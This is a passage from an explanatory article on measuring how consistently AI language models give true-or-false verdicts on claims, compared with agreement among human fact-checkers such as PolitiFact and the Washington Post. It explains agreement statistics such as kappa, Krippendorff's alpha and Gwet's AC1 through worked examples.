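# Measuring how consistently AI models judge claims true or false, against agreement among human fact-checkers

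## Truth verdicts and the kinds of consistency

A truth verdict is the label, such as True, Mostly False or False, that a fact-checker gives a factual claim. Two American newspapers built regular features around such labels in 2007, and outlets in many other countries now do similar work. People and online platforms also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether claims are true. The same model may label a claim Mostly True one day and Half True the next, and two models may give the same claim contradictory labels.

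Consistency is the degree to which several judgements of one claim agree. Deciding whether a model has too little of it requires a comparison, and human fact-checkers are the obvious candidate because they also differ over the same claims. But "human agreement" can mean agreement between two rival outlets that rate one statement, or between one journalist's ratings of the same statement years apart, and there is no reason to expect those figures to be equal. The central question is therefore which human figure to compare with each model figure.

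### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

A fact-checking outlet picks statements that matter to the public, researches them and publishes articles that lay out the evidence. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group at Duke University. Most outlets attach a rating to the article. Around 2019, the Lab put the share at 70% of 188 outlets, according to Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*.

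Fact-checkers leave out opinions and predictions. After a semester at the American outlet PolitiFact, Haas reported in *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated* that fact-checkers also prioritize claims whose falsehood is not obvious to the average person. Published fact-checks therefore probably test a model on harder claims than a random sample of factual statements would.

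PolitiFact began in 2007 at a Florida newspaper, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute now owns it. Under PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, a reporter contacts the person who made the statement, reviews what other fact-checkers have found, searches the web and databases, and consults experts, with a preference for original documents over second-hand accounts. The reporter then proposes a rating on the Truth-O-Meter, a verdict scale with six steps. PolitiFact's founder, Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, defined them roughly like this:

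| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

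The steps are unevenly spaced, and they do not all measure the same thing. Half True and Mostly False differ mainly in whether the missing facts are "important" or "critical". False and Pants on Fire differ only in how absurd the claim is, so two editors who disagree over which of these to choose still agree that the statement is false.

According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), the reporter and an assigning editor agree on a rating, and the editor takes it to two more editors. The group discusses whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements before. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. The researcher Lucas Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings. By his account in Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, panels preferred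 unanimity and usually reached it, often within 10 to 15 minutes, but some meetings ran for hours, and one panel could not rule until someone replaced an indecisive member.

Readers see only the published verdict, which can conceal a disagreement that crossed the middle of the scale. The Reynolds Journalism Institute describes such a case as an example of guarding against bias. PolitiFact's Washington team leaned towards rating a claim by Donald Trump about polling numbers Mostly False, until an editor in Florida argued from PolitiFact's precedents that the number was wrong but not misleading. PolitiFact published the rating as Mostly True.

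The Washington Post's Fact Checker column used a different scale. One Pinocchio meant some shading of the facts without outright falsehood, and two meant significant omissions or exaggerations, possibly with some factual error. Three meant significant factual error or obvious contradiction, and four meant "whoppers". A wholly true claim earned a Geppetto check mark. In 2023 the column's small staff consisted mainly of the columnist Glenn Kessler and a video producer, according to his team's application, which Susca (2023) assessed for the International Fact-Checking Network in *The Washington Post Fact Checker*. The Post abandoned the column after Kessler left in July 2025, but researchers can still compare its archived ratings with PolitiFact's.

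That comparison is awkward because the two scales don't convert neatly. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter (2017) that One Pinocchio could correspond to Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to Half True or Mostly False. Kessler spoke of a "fuzzy line" between Two and Three, and he told the Columbia Journalism Review that his team could spend hours debating whether a claim deserved Three or Four. The Post could also give a politician more Pinocchios over time for repeating a debunked statistic, so the same sentence could properly receive two different ratings. The Truth-O-Meter definitions have no such rule.

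FactCheck.org, the third of the large American outlets, uses no rating scale. Its co-founder Brooks Jackson argued that some statements are clearly true and others provably false, but that there is no agreed method for grading those in between. Adair partly accepts this. In Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022), he conceded that reducing a complex article to Half True is subjective, but defended the rating as a service to readers who will not read a thousand words. If Jackson is right, some of the disagreement among human fact-checkers over these in-between statements is not error, and more careful checking would not remove it.

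### How a language model reaches a verdict

A language model has no panel, and its only house rules are those its user or operator supplies. It starts from a prompt, a text that contains the claim, usually an instruction, and sometimes a list of permitted labels. From that text the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Many recent models generate long reasoning this way before they answer, so a chance difference early on can lead to a different argument and verdict.

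Suppose a model, over many runs, labels a claim Half True 60% of the time, Mostly True 30% and False 10%. Half True is its modal verdict, the one it gives most often, but two runs will match only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). A user who asks once sees a single confident answer and can't tell how much the verdicts vary.

Some systems also search the web and add what they find to the prompt. The search engine may return different pages on different days, which is another possible source of variation in the verdict. It may also return a published fact-check of the claim being judged, so a match between the model and PolitiFact may show only that the model repeated the rating in PolitiFact's article.

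Finally, someone has to assign the answer a label. This is easy if the prompt required one word from a list. If the model wrote a paragraph saying the claim is "largely right but lacks context", a person or a second program must decide whether that means Mostly True or Half True. Two answers that mean the same thing can get different labels at this step, which makes the model look less consistent than it was.

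### Five comparisons on one claim

In arguing against rating scales, Jackson used the example of a US senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40% of Americans called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. According to Jackson's account, which Ballotpedia reproduces, PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson would have called it false and noted that conservatives were still the largest group. The table compares those verdicts with invented ones from two language models.

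| Rater | Verdict on "a majority of Americans are conservative" |
|---|---|
| Model A, first run (invented) | Half True |
| Model A, second run (invented) | Mostly True |
| Model B (invented) | False |
| PolitiFact, at first | Mostly True |
| PolitiFact, later | Half True |
| Jackson | False |

**A model with itself.** Model A's two runs differ by one step. How often such runs match is the model's self-consistency.

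**A model with another model.** Model A's first-run verdict is two steps away from Model B's. Comparing their verdicts measures inter-rater agreement, the agreement between different raters, which can be low even if each model gives the same verdicts every time it runs.

Whether **a model agrees with a human** fact-checker on this claim depends on which run, fact-checker and date the tester picks. Model B matches Jackson. Model A's first run matches PolitiFact's revised rating, and its second run matches the original one.

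One kind of consistency is between two human fact-checkers. PolitiFact and Jackson first reached opposite verdicts, if Mostly True counts as true. Both accepted the same evidence, the 40% figure, but they disagreed about how to treat a speaker who had a point and misstated it.

**A human's consistency with their own earlier verdicts** is often overlooked. PolitiFact's revision comes close to an example, but the verdicts were an outlet's rather than one person's, and different editors may have sat on the panel. Kessler described a clearer case to the Reynolds Journalism Institute. After he rated a claim, a reader wrote to say that he had already rated it years before, and he found that the two Pinocchio ratings were the same. Measuring this kind of consistency would require many such pairs.

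The fifth comparison is easy to overlook, but it is needed as the human counterpart of the first. Suppose a model repeats its verdict on 90% of claims, while two outlets agree with each other on 70%. These figures don't show that the model is more consistent than people are, because the 90% compares one rater with itself, while the 70% compares two raters who may read the same claim differently for good reasons. The model's 90% should be compared with the rate at which one fact-checker, given the same claims again, would repeat the earlier verdicts. Agreement between outlets is a fairer comparison for agreement between models. It also suits the comparison of a model with a human, since it shows how well a second human would have done in the model's place.

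Even the matched pairs differ in how their ratings are produced. A Truth-O-Meter rating comes from a vote after discussion, while a single model run resembles one person's first opinion. PolitiFact's panels also consult past rulings, and Susca reports the Post team's statement that it frequently went back to earlier fact-checks to rate similar claims alike. A model in a fresh conversation has no such record unless someone provides it. Some of the consistency in published ratings therefore comes from these records, and a fair test would either give them to the model or withhold them from the humans. The choice between these options and the level of consistency to demand both depend on the intended use.

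### Consistency and accuracy

High consistency is no evidence of accuracy. A model that answers "False" to every claim is perfectly consistent across runs and rewordings, but it is wrong about every true claim.

Such a model can even look accurate if the tester chooses the claims badly. FactCheck.org does not publish checks of true statements, as its director Eugene Kiely told Haas, so a model that always answered "False" would agree with most of its published checks. This is one reason researchers correct agreement figures for matches expected by chance.

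Inconsistency limits accuracy, although consistency does not guarantee it. If a claim has one correct label, a model that gives it two different labels on two runs was wrong at least once. If a model gives its most common verdict on only 80% of runs for each claim, its average accuracy cannot exceed 80%. This argument is strong for claims that are plainly true or plainly false, but weaker in the middle of the scale, where it is doubtful that Half True is correct and Mostly True is wrong.

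### Why a verdict changes

A verdict can change because of noise, different wording, or new evidence, but only new evidence is a good reason for it to change.

Noise is variation that has nothing to do with the claim. In a model it comes mostly from the random sampling of tokens, and in a newsroom it might come from which editors are on shift. Slow drift in standards is harder to spot. Poynter raised the possibility that editors' judgement, like that of Supreme Court justices, shifts over the years. A company can cause a similar shift all at once by replacing its model with a new version. The speaker's identity can also affect the verdict. Kessler recalled that his team nearly gave Trump One Pinocchio, until he reflected that Barack Obama would have received more for the same statement.

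Wording needs more care because some changes of wording change the claim. "Conservatives outnumber liberals in America" makes a different claim from the senator's and deserves a different verdict. For this reason, PolitiFact instructs its staff in its principles to pay attention to a claim's exact words. "Most Americans are conservative" means the same as what the senator said, so a rater who gives it a different verdict is responding to style.

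New evidence should change a verdict. When PolitiFact finds that it has made a significant mistake, it reconvenes the three editors. If the rating changes, it adds a correction at the top of the article and archives the old version. But PolitiFact judges a statement by the information available when the speaker made it, so later facts do not count against the speaker. A model with web access may not follow this rule. Asked in March and again in June about an unemployment figure, it may give two different verdicts because the official figure has changed, and both can be right if the question was whether the claim is true now. If the June search only returned different old articles, the change was noise. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to fix the date in the prompt and keep a copy of the pages the model retrieved.

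## How agreement between verdicts is calculated

Every agreement statistic starts from a table of verdicts, with a row for each claim and a column for each rater. Each column can hold verdicts from an outlet, a journalist or one run of a model, so the same formulas can measure both self-consistency and inter-rater agreement.

The raters must have worked independently. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of these statistics, cites the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff's rule that if raters discuss their judgements and settle them by majority vote, the results cannot show whether other raters would have reached the same judgements. PolitiFact's panels of three editors work this way, so a high rate of unanimous votes is weak evidence of how often editors agree. Ratings from separate outlets are better evidence, but PolitiFact's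 reporters consult other outlets' findings, which probably makes the verdicts somewhat more alike.

### Two raters

Raw agreement is the number of claims with matching verdicts divided by the number of claims. Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims on a three-step scale, with these invented results:

| | B: True | B: Half True | B: False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: True** | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
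| **A: Half True** | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| **A: False** | 2 | 8 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The matches lie on the diagonal, so raw agreement is (20 + 14 + 30) / 100, or 64%.

Some matches between two fact-checkers would occur even if both assigned labels without reading the claims. Two raters who pick at random between two labels match half the time, while on a six-step scale like the Truth-O-Meter they match one time in six. A raw agreement of 64% is therefore more impressive with six labels than with two. For the same reason, merging six labels into True and False usually raises the raw agreement for the same verdicts.

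Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is found by multiplying the share of claims to which A gave each label by the share to which B gave it, then adding up the products. Here that is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.45. The checkers achieved 45% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

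Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. A strict outlet and a lenient one therefore have lower chance agreement than two outlets with similar habits, so the same raw agreement gives them a higher kappa. Artstein and Poesio defend this with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The analysts seldom agree, but when both recommend buying, the advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. To assess whether other raters would reproduce the verdicts, however, Artstein and Poesio recommend a statistic that pools the raters' labels before estimating chance agreement. With two raters, that statistic is Scott's pi. In practice kappa and pi usually differ very little, and in the table above they are identical because A used each label as often as B did.

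### Ordered scales

Cohen's kappa penalizes a split between True and Half True as heavily as one between True and False, which makes it a poor fit for fact-checking. Of the 36 disagreements in the table, 32 are between verdicts one step apart on the scale, and only four are polar, meaning between a verdict of true and a verdict of false.

Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, sets a penalty for each pair of labels:

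weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With penalties of 0 for a match, 0.5 for a one-step disagreement and 1 for a polar disagreement, the average observed penalty is (32 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) / 100 = 0.20. The average expected by chance is 0.45, so weighted kappa is 0.56. Many researchers square the distances instead, which lowers the one-step penalty to 0.25. The averages become 0.12 and 0.345, and weighted kappa rises to 0.65. The same 100 pairs of verdicts give an unweighted kappa of 0.45 and weighted kappas of 0.56 and 0.65, so a reported weighted kappa means little unless the researcher also states the weights.

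Both sets of weights treat the steps between adjacent ratings as equal, but the steps on PolitiFact's scale are unequal. A researcher could reasonably penalize a disagreement between False and Pants on Fire less than one between Half True and Mostly False. But Artstein and Poesio warn that the freedom to choose weights makes the resulting values harder to interpret. A researcher could also try several sets of weights and keep the one that gives the best result, so it is safer to choose the weights before looking at the verdicts.

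### Many raters and missing verdicts

With more than two raters, some claims will have partial agreement. In 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss dealt with this by counting pairs. If a claim has n verdicts, and n_k of them carry label k, then

agreement on the claim = sum over labels of n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If four of five raters say False and one says True, agreement on that claim is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, because six of the ten possible pairs match. Observed agreement is the average over all claims. For chance agreement, Fleiss pooled all the verdicts and added up the squares of each label's share. Putting observed and chance agreement into the same formula as before gives Fleiss' kappa.

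Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa as its name suggests, and Artstein and Poesio trace this confusion through decades of papers. Like Scott's pi, it calculates chance agreement from label frequencies pooled across all raters. This suits repeated runs of the same model, since the runs don't differ systematically in how often they give each label. But the standard formula needs the same number of verdicts on every claim, and it treats all disagreements as equal even when the labels are ordered.

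Published fact-checks rarely meet the first condition. Each outlet chooses its own claims, so a table with a column for every outlet would be mostly empty. Krippendorff's alpha copes with the gaps:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The calculation measures observed disagreement by comparing pairs of verdicts on the same claim, and expected disagreement by comparing pairs from the whole table, regardless of claim. It excludes claims with only one verdict, since they have no pairs. For the rest, it divides each pair's weight by the claim's number of verdicts minus one, so that a claim with six raters does not have disproportionate influence compared with a claim with two.

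The nominal version of Krippendorff's alpha treats the difference between two verdicts as 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. This makes it almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, with a small correction for sample size. In the simplest example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers match on six of ten items. Their alpha is only 0.095, because they would be expected to match on more than half the items by chance.

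The ordinal version of alpha bases the distance between two labels on how often the raters used each label. The distance is the total count for the two labels and any labels between them, minus half the combined count of the two labels themselves. This distance is then squared. In the three-step table, A and B together gave 60 verdicts of True, 60 of Half True and 80 of False. The distance from True to Half True is 120 − 60 = 60, which gives 3,600 when squared. The distance from Half True to False is 140 − 70 = 70, which gives 4,900, and from True to False it is 200 − 70 = 130, which gives 16,900. A disagreement between True and False therefore counts three to five times as much as a one-step disagreement. With these distances, alpha is 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the nominal version.

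Nobody has to choose those weights, which is an advantage over weighted kappa. The drawback is that the distance between the same two labels can change from one set of claims to another.

In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items, and seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Nominal alpha is 0.743 and ordinal alpha is 0.815, which indicates that many of the disagreements were between neighbouring ranks. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) propose alpha as the standard measure because it works for any number of raters, any type of scale, and incomplete data. This is a strong case for using alpha to compare outlets, but alpha cannot correct for the reason the data are incomplete. If two outlets tend to check the same claim only when it is notorious, their agreement on the claims they both check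 may not be typical of their other work.

### When almost every claim is false

Chance correction can give surprising results when one label dominates. Suppose a model judges 100 claims twice, labelling each one True or False. The table shows two invented sets of claims on which the model changes its verdict equally often.

| | Mostly false claims | Balanced claims |
|---|---|---|
| False both times | 93 | 47 |
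| True both times | 1 | 47 |
| False, then True | 3 | 3 |
| True, then False | 3 | 3 |
| **Raw agreement** | 94% | 94% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In the set where most claims are false, the model labels 96% of claims False on each pass. Chance agreement is therefore 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.9232. Actual agreement is 0.0168 above chance, out of a possible 0.0768, so kappa is 0.0168 / 0.0768, or 0.22. In the balanced set, chance agreement is only 0.5 and actual agreement is 0.44 above that, so kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88.

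Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the mostly false set, the model labelled four claims True on the first pass and only one of those four True again on the second, a share close to the kappa of 0.22. The 94% agreement comes almost entirely from claims that the model labelled False twice, and a model that answered False by default would agree with itself just as often on those claims.

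The statistician Kilem Gwet takes the opposite view. His 2008 paper *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* has an example in which two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 subjects, yet Scott's pi is slightly negative, at −0.03. Gwet considers that absurd. His argument is that agreement by chance requires somebody to guess, and kappa is calculated as if every rating might be a guess. His alternative, AC1, keeps the kappa formula but estimates chance agreement differently:

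chance agreement for AC1 = sum over labels of p_k(1 − p_k) / (q − 1)

Here p_k is the pooled share of verdicts with label k, and q is the number of labels. On a two-label scale, a guess matches the other verdict half the time. Gwet estimates how often raters guess by looking at how evenly they use the labels. Constant guessing would split the verdicts 50–50, so a lopsided split suggests little guessing. For the set in which most claims are false, chance agreement becomes 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0768, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768), or about 0.94.

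Gwet tested the idea by simulating two raters who guessed 5% of the time, in a population where 95% of subjects had a trait. Cohen's kappa came out 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. But this result depends heavily on his assumption that the raters were always right when they did not guess. A model that always answers False gets a perfect AC1 of 1 across repeated runs without recognizing a single true claim, while its kappa is undefined (0/0). Gwet's own example has a similar weakness, since his two raters never agreed on the rare label.

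AC1 is therefore a reasonable measure of how repeatable the verdicts are on a particular set of claims. Kappa is a better measure of whether a rater can repeatedly tell true claims from false ones, but when few claims are true, the verdicts on a single claim can change it greatly. If the model had called its one twice-True claim False both times, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would fall from 0.22 to −0.03. If it had called one more claim True twice and one fewer False twice, kappa would be 0.37. A kappa from such data needs a confidence interval, which researchers can get by drawing many random samples of the claims, with replacement, and recalculating kappa for each.

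Claims drawn from an archive like FactCheck.org's, which leaves out true statements, will be heavily skewed toward False, while someone who builds a test for models may balance True and False by hand. Two human raters could then have a kappa of 0.22 on the archive and a model 0.88 on the balanced test, even though raw agreement was the same in both cases. Even a moderate imbalance can lower kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against the share of cases with the more common label, and the effect becomes evident above 60%.

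The fairest remedy is to have the model and the humans judge the same claims. Publishing the full table of counts also helps, because readers can then work out the agreement on each label. In the mostly false set, the model gave eight True verdicts over the two passes, and two of them (25%) matched the verdict on the other pass. For False verdicts, the figure was 97%. These percentages are easier to understand than a choice between 0.22 and 0.94.

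*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC2 as an extension of AC1 that handles ordered scales. The next table shows where each statistic applies.

| Statistic | Raters | Near misses count as partial agreement? | Missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | No | Uses claims that both raters judged |
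| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Uses claims that both raters judged |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Yes, with weights the researcher chooses | Uses claims that both raters judged |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | No | Standard formula needs equal numbers |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes, in the ordinal version | Allows gaps |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | No | Standard formula needs equal numbers |

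### Repeated runs of one model

Researchers who put one claim to a model many times have at least three ways to describe the result.

- **Unanimity** is the share of claims on which every run gives the same verdict.
- **Match with the modal verdict** is the share of runs that give the claim's most common verdict, averaged over claims.
- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of all pairs of runs on the same claim that match, which is also the observed agreement in Fleiss' kappa.

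These can be very different numbers. Take a two-label scale and a model that gives its modal verdict 90% of the time on every claim. Two runs match if both give the modal verdict or both give the other one, so pairwise agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Unanimity over n runs is 0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ, and it keeps falling because each further run is another opportunity for a stray verdict:

| Runs per claim | Match with modal verdict | Pairwise agreement | Unanimity |
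|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | 90% | 82% | 12% |

Every row describes the same model. A headline could correctly say either that the model "contradicted itself on 65% of claims" in ten runs or that it gave its usual answer 90% of the time.

Real models are probably more consistent on some claims than on others. Suppose another model always gives the same verdict on 80% of claims and is equally likely to answer true or false on the other 20%. Its average match with the modal verdict is again 90%, but pairwise agreement is now 90% as well, and unanimity over ten runs is 80% instead of 35%. Unanimity would stay at about 80% with more runs, because the model never changes its verdict on that share of claims. Users would find the two models quite different despite the same 90% average, so the distribution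 of agreement across claims is worth publishing.

Pairwise agreement and the match with the modal verdict are even less closely related on scales with more labels. In the earlier example, a model split its verdicts 60–30–10 over three labels, which gave 46% pairwise agreement. If the remaining 40% had all carried one label, pairwise agreement would have been 52%, but the match with the modal verdict would still have been 60%.

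A small number of runs also inflates the match with the modal verdict, because the tester has to find the modal verdict from the same runs. The table's 90% assumes that the tester already knows it. With three runs on a two-label scale, at least two must agree, so the measured match can never be below 67%. If the model is equally likely to give either label for a claim, the true match is 50%, but the measured match averages 75% over three runs and 62% over ten. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, so it is better for comparing experiments with different numbers of runs.

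"Flip rate" has no fixed meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions complied with a safety policy, but the same measurement applies to fact-checking. They sent each model an identical prompt three times, with the temperature at zero to minimize random variation, and calculated the share of the three possible pairs of verdicts that differed. For the 90% model above, that flip rate would be 18%. Counting the runs that departed from the most common verdict would give 10%, and counting the claims with any change over three runs would give 27%.

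Weng and colleagues used this figure as a baseline. When they reworded the policy, they subtracted the baseline from the new flip rate to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. They used the majority verdict of the three identical runs as each item's reference point. The same subtraction works for reworded claims. It is fair only if both rates compare verdicts in the same way, because a single run will usually differ less often from a majority verdict than from another single run.

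Pairwise agreement is the natural choice for comparing models with people. When researchers compare two fact-checking outlets, each outlet gives one verdict per claim, so the result measures agreement within a pair. Unanimity over ten runs of a model would be comparable only to unanimity among ten fact-checkers, and few claims get that many independent checks.

### How noise limits agreement with others

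A rater who is inconsistent with itself cannot agree perfectly with anyone else. For numerical scores, such as truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. A rater's reliability is the correlation their scores would have with a second, equally noisy set of scores from the same rater. The true correlation between two raters is the correlation we would see if we averaged each rater's scores over very many repetitions to remove the noise. Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two raters' reliabilities.

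Suppose a model's scores have a reliability of 0.90 and a fact-checker's have a reliability of 0.64. Even if their underlying judgements were identical, the expected correlation between their scores would be only √(0.90 × 0.64), or about 0.76. An observed correlation of 0.72 is therefore about 95% of the maximum expected for these two raters.

The formula also shows how a model can seem to do better than a human. If two fact-checkers have identical underlying judgements and a reliability of 0.64 each, their scores would correlate at 0.64. The model's scores correlate with either fact-checker's at up to 0.76 because they are less noisy. This higher correlation doesn't show that the model understands the claims better than the second fact-checker does.

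Spearman's result depends on the two raters' errors being independent. If a model and a fact-checker relied on the same misleading article, their errors would coincide, and the observed correlation could exceed the limit.

The formula does not carry over directly to kappa on labels, because kappa, unlike correlation, depends on exact matches. If one fact-checker always rates claims exactly one step more harshly than another, the correlation between their numbered labels is 1, but the labels never match and kappa is below zero. On a two-label scale, kappa equals the correlation if one rater uses each label as often as the other does. If the raters use the labels at different rates, or the scale has more than two labels, Spearman's square root no longer gives a limit for kappa.

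For labels, it is safer to calculate the limit on agreement directly from the verdicts. Suppose a model gives its modal verdict 90% of the time on a two-label scale and a human does so 80% of the time. If they have the same modal verdict on every claim, they will match on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of claims. That is below the model's 82% agreement with itself but above the human's 68%. The 26% disagreement would not be evidence that the model and the human interpret claims differently.

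### The customary cut-offs

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

The statisticians Landis and Koch needed consistent labels for levels of agreement in one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists gave 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg the same class. This gives a kappa of about 0.21, at the bottom of the range Landis and Koch labelled Fair. They offered no evidence for the boundaries between labels and called them "clearly arbitrary".

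Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. In a 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, he observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8, as would be expected from attenuation. In 1996 the computational linguist Jean Carletta introduced the thresholds to her field, where reliability above 0.8 was considered good and reliability between 0.667 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff was originally far more cautious about the lower threshold than those who later used it. By 2004 Krippendorff regarded 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose, and even that as "a pretty low standard".

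Landis and Koch's scale and Krippendorff's rule can conflict. The three-step table of fact-checkers gave a weighted kappa of 0.65 with squared distances, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's rule. With ordinary kappa, agreement on the same verdicts was "moderate". The model that changed its verdict on six claims in 100 was rated "fair" or "almost perfect", depending on how many of the claims were true.

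Landis and Koch's labels are even less suited to AC1 than to kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same ratings by one pair of clinicians. It uses the scale to label the kappa "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial". The radiology guide calls this use of the scale inappropriate because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable.

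Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Krippendorff's thresholds are meant for deciding whether hand-coded data are good enough to support research conclusions, not whether a model's verdicts are consistent enough to show to readers. A model could also fall short of 0.8 on claims where human fact-checkers fall even further short.

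## How often published fact-checks agree

Fact-checking outlets choose their own claims, so a researcher comparing two outlets must first find claims that both have rated. The researcher then has to convert both sets of labels to one scale and decide how close two verdicts must be to count as a match. These choices affect the results so much that estimates of agreement range from 64% to more than 99%.

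### PolitiFact and the Washington Post

The best-known comparison, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), covers statements by candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. It uses 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Washington Post's Fact Checker, dating from September 2013 to November 2016. Two raters compared the articles' titles and sorted the claims as overlapping, murky or neither, according to the *Matching claims appendix* to a later study that reused the data (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). The raters found 77 overlapping claims, or 6.5% of PolitiFact's checks and 24% of the Post's.

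In an earlier working paper, Lim had put both sets of ratings on a five-step scale:

| Step | PolitiFact | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto check mark |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio |
| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios |
| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios |
| 5 | False or Pants on Fire | Four Pinocchios |

In the published article, the two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 claims (64%) and close ratings to another 22. Their ratings of the other six claims were further apart.

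The kappa fell from 0.52 in the working paper to 0.47 in the published article. The first figure comes from the working paper's abstract, as reproduced in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites the second, and the Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024) identifies it as Cohen's kappa. The Washington Stand belongs to an advocacy group that has disputed fact-checks of its own posts, but its description is consistent with the raw agreement of 64%. A kappa of 0.47 would then imply chance agreement of about 31%, which is plausible for five labels used unevenly. Both kappas are far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.8, although ordinary kappa gives no credit for the 22 close ratings.

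Lim found that fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on claims around Half True and Mostly False. She suggests that politicians are sometimes deliberately ambiguous, which probably explains part of the difference. The scale would also produce some of this pattern by itself, because fact-checkers can differ from a middle rating in two directions but from a rating at either end in only one. The conversion between scales is also least reliable in the middle, where Two Pinocchios can mean either Half True or Mostly False, so some of the one-step differences may be the same judgement with different labels.

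The working paper drew headlines for a different number. It split the scale in two between steps 3 and 4, and reported that 14 of 70 statements had "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter checked the paper's tables and found no claim that one outlet had rated at step 1 and the other at step 4 or 5. Seven of the 14 statements had ratings only one step apart, which counted as opposites because they fell on either side of the split. PolitiFact had rated four of these Mostly False where the Post gave Two Pinocchios, and three Half True where the Post gave Three Pinocchios.

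### Snopes and PolitiFact

Matching claims by hand limits a study to a few dozen pairs. Lee and colleagues' *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) instead used software to compare PolitiFact with Snopes, which checks internet rumours as well as politics. It covered January 2016 to August 2022, during which Snopes published 11,639 checks and PolitiFact published 10,710.

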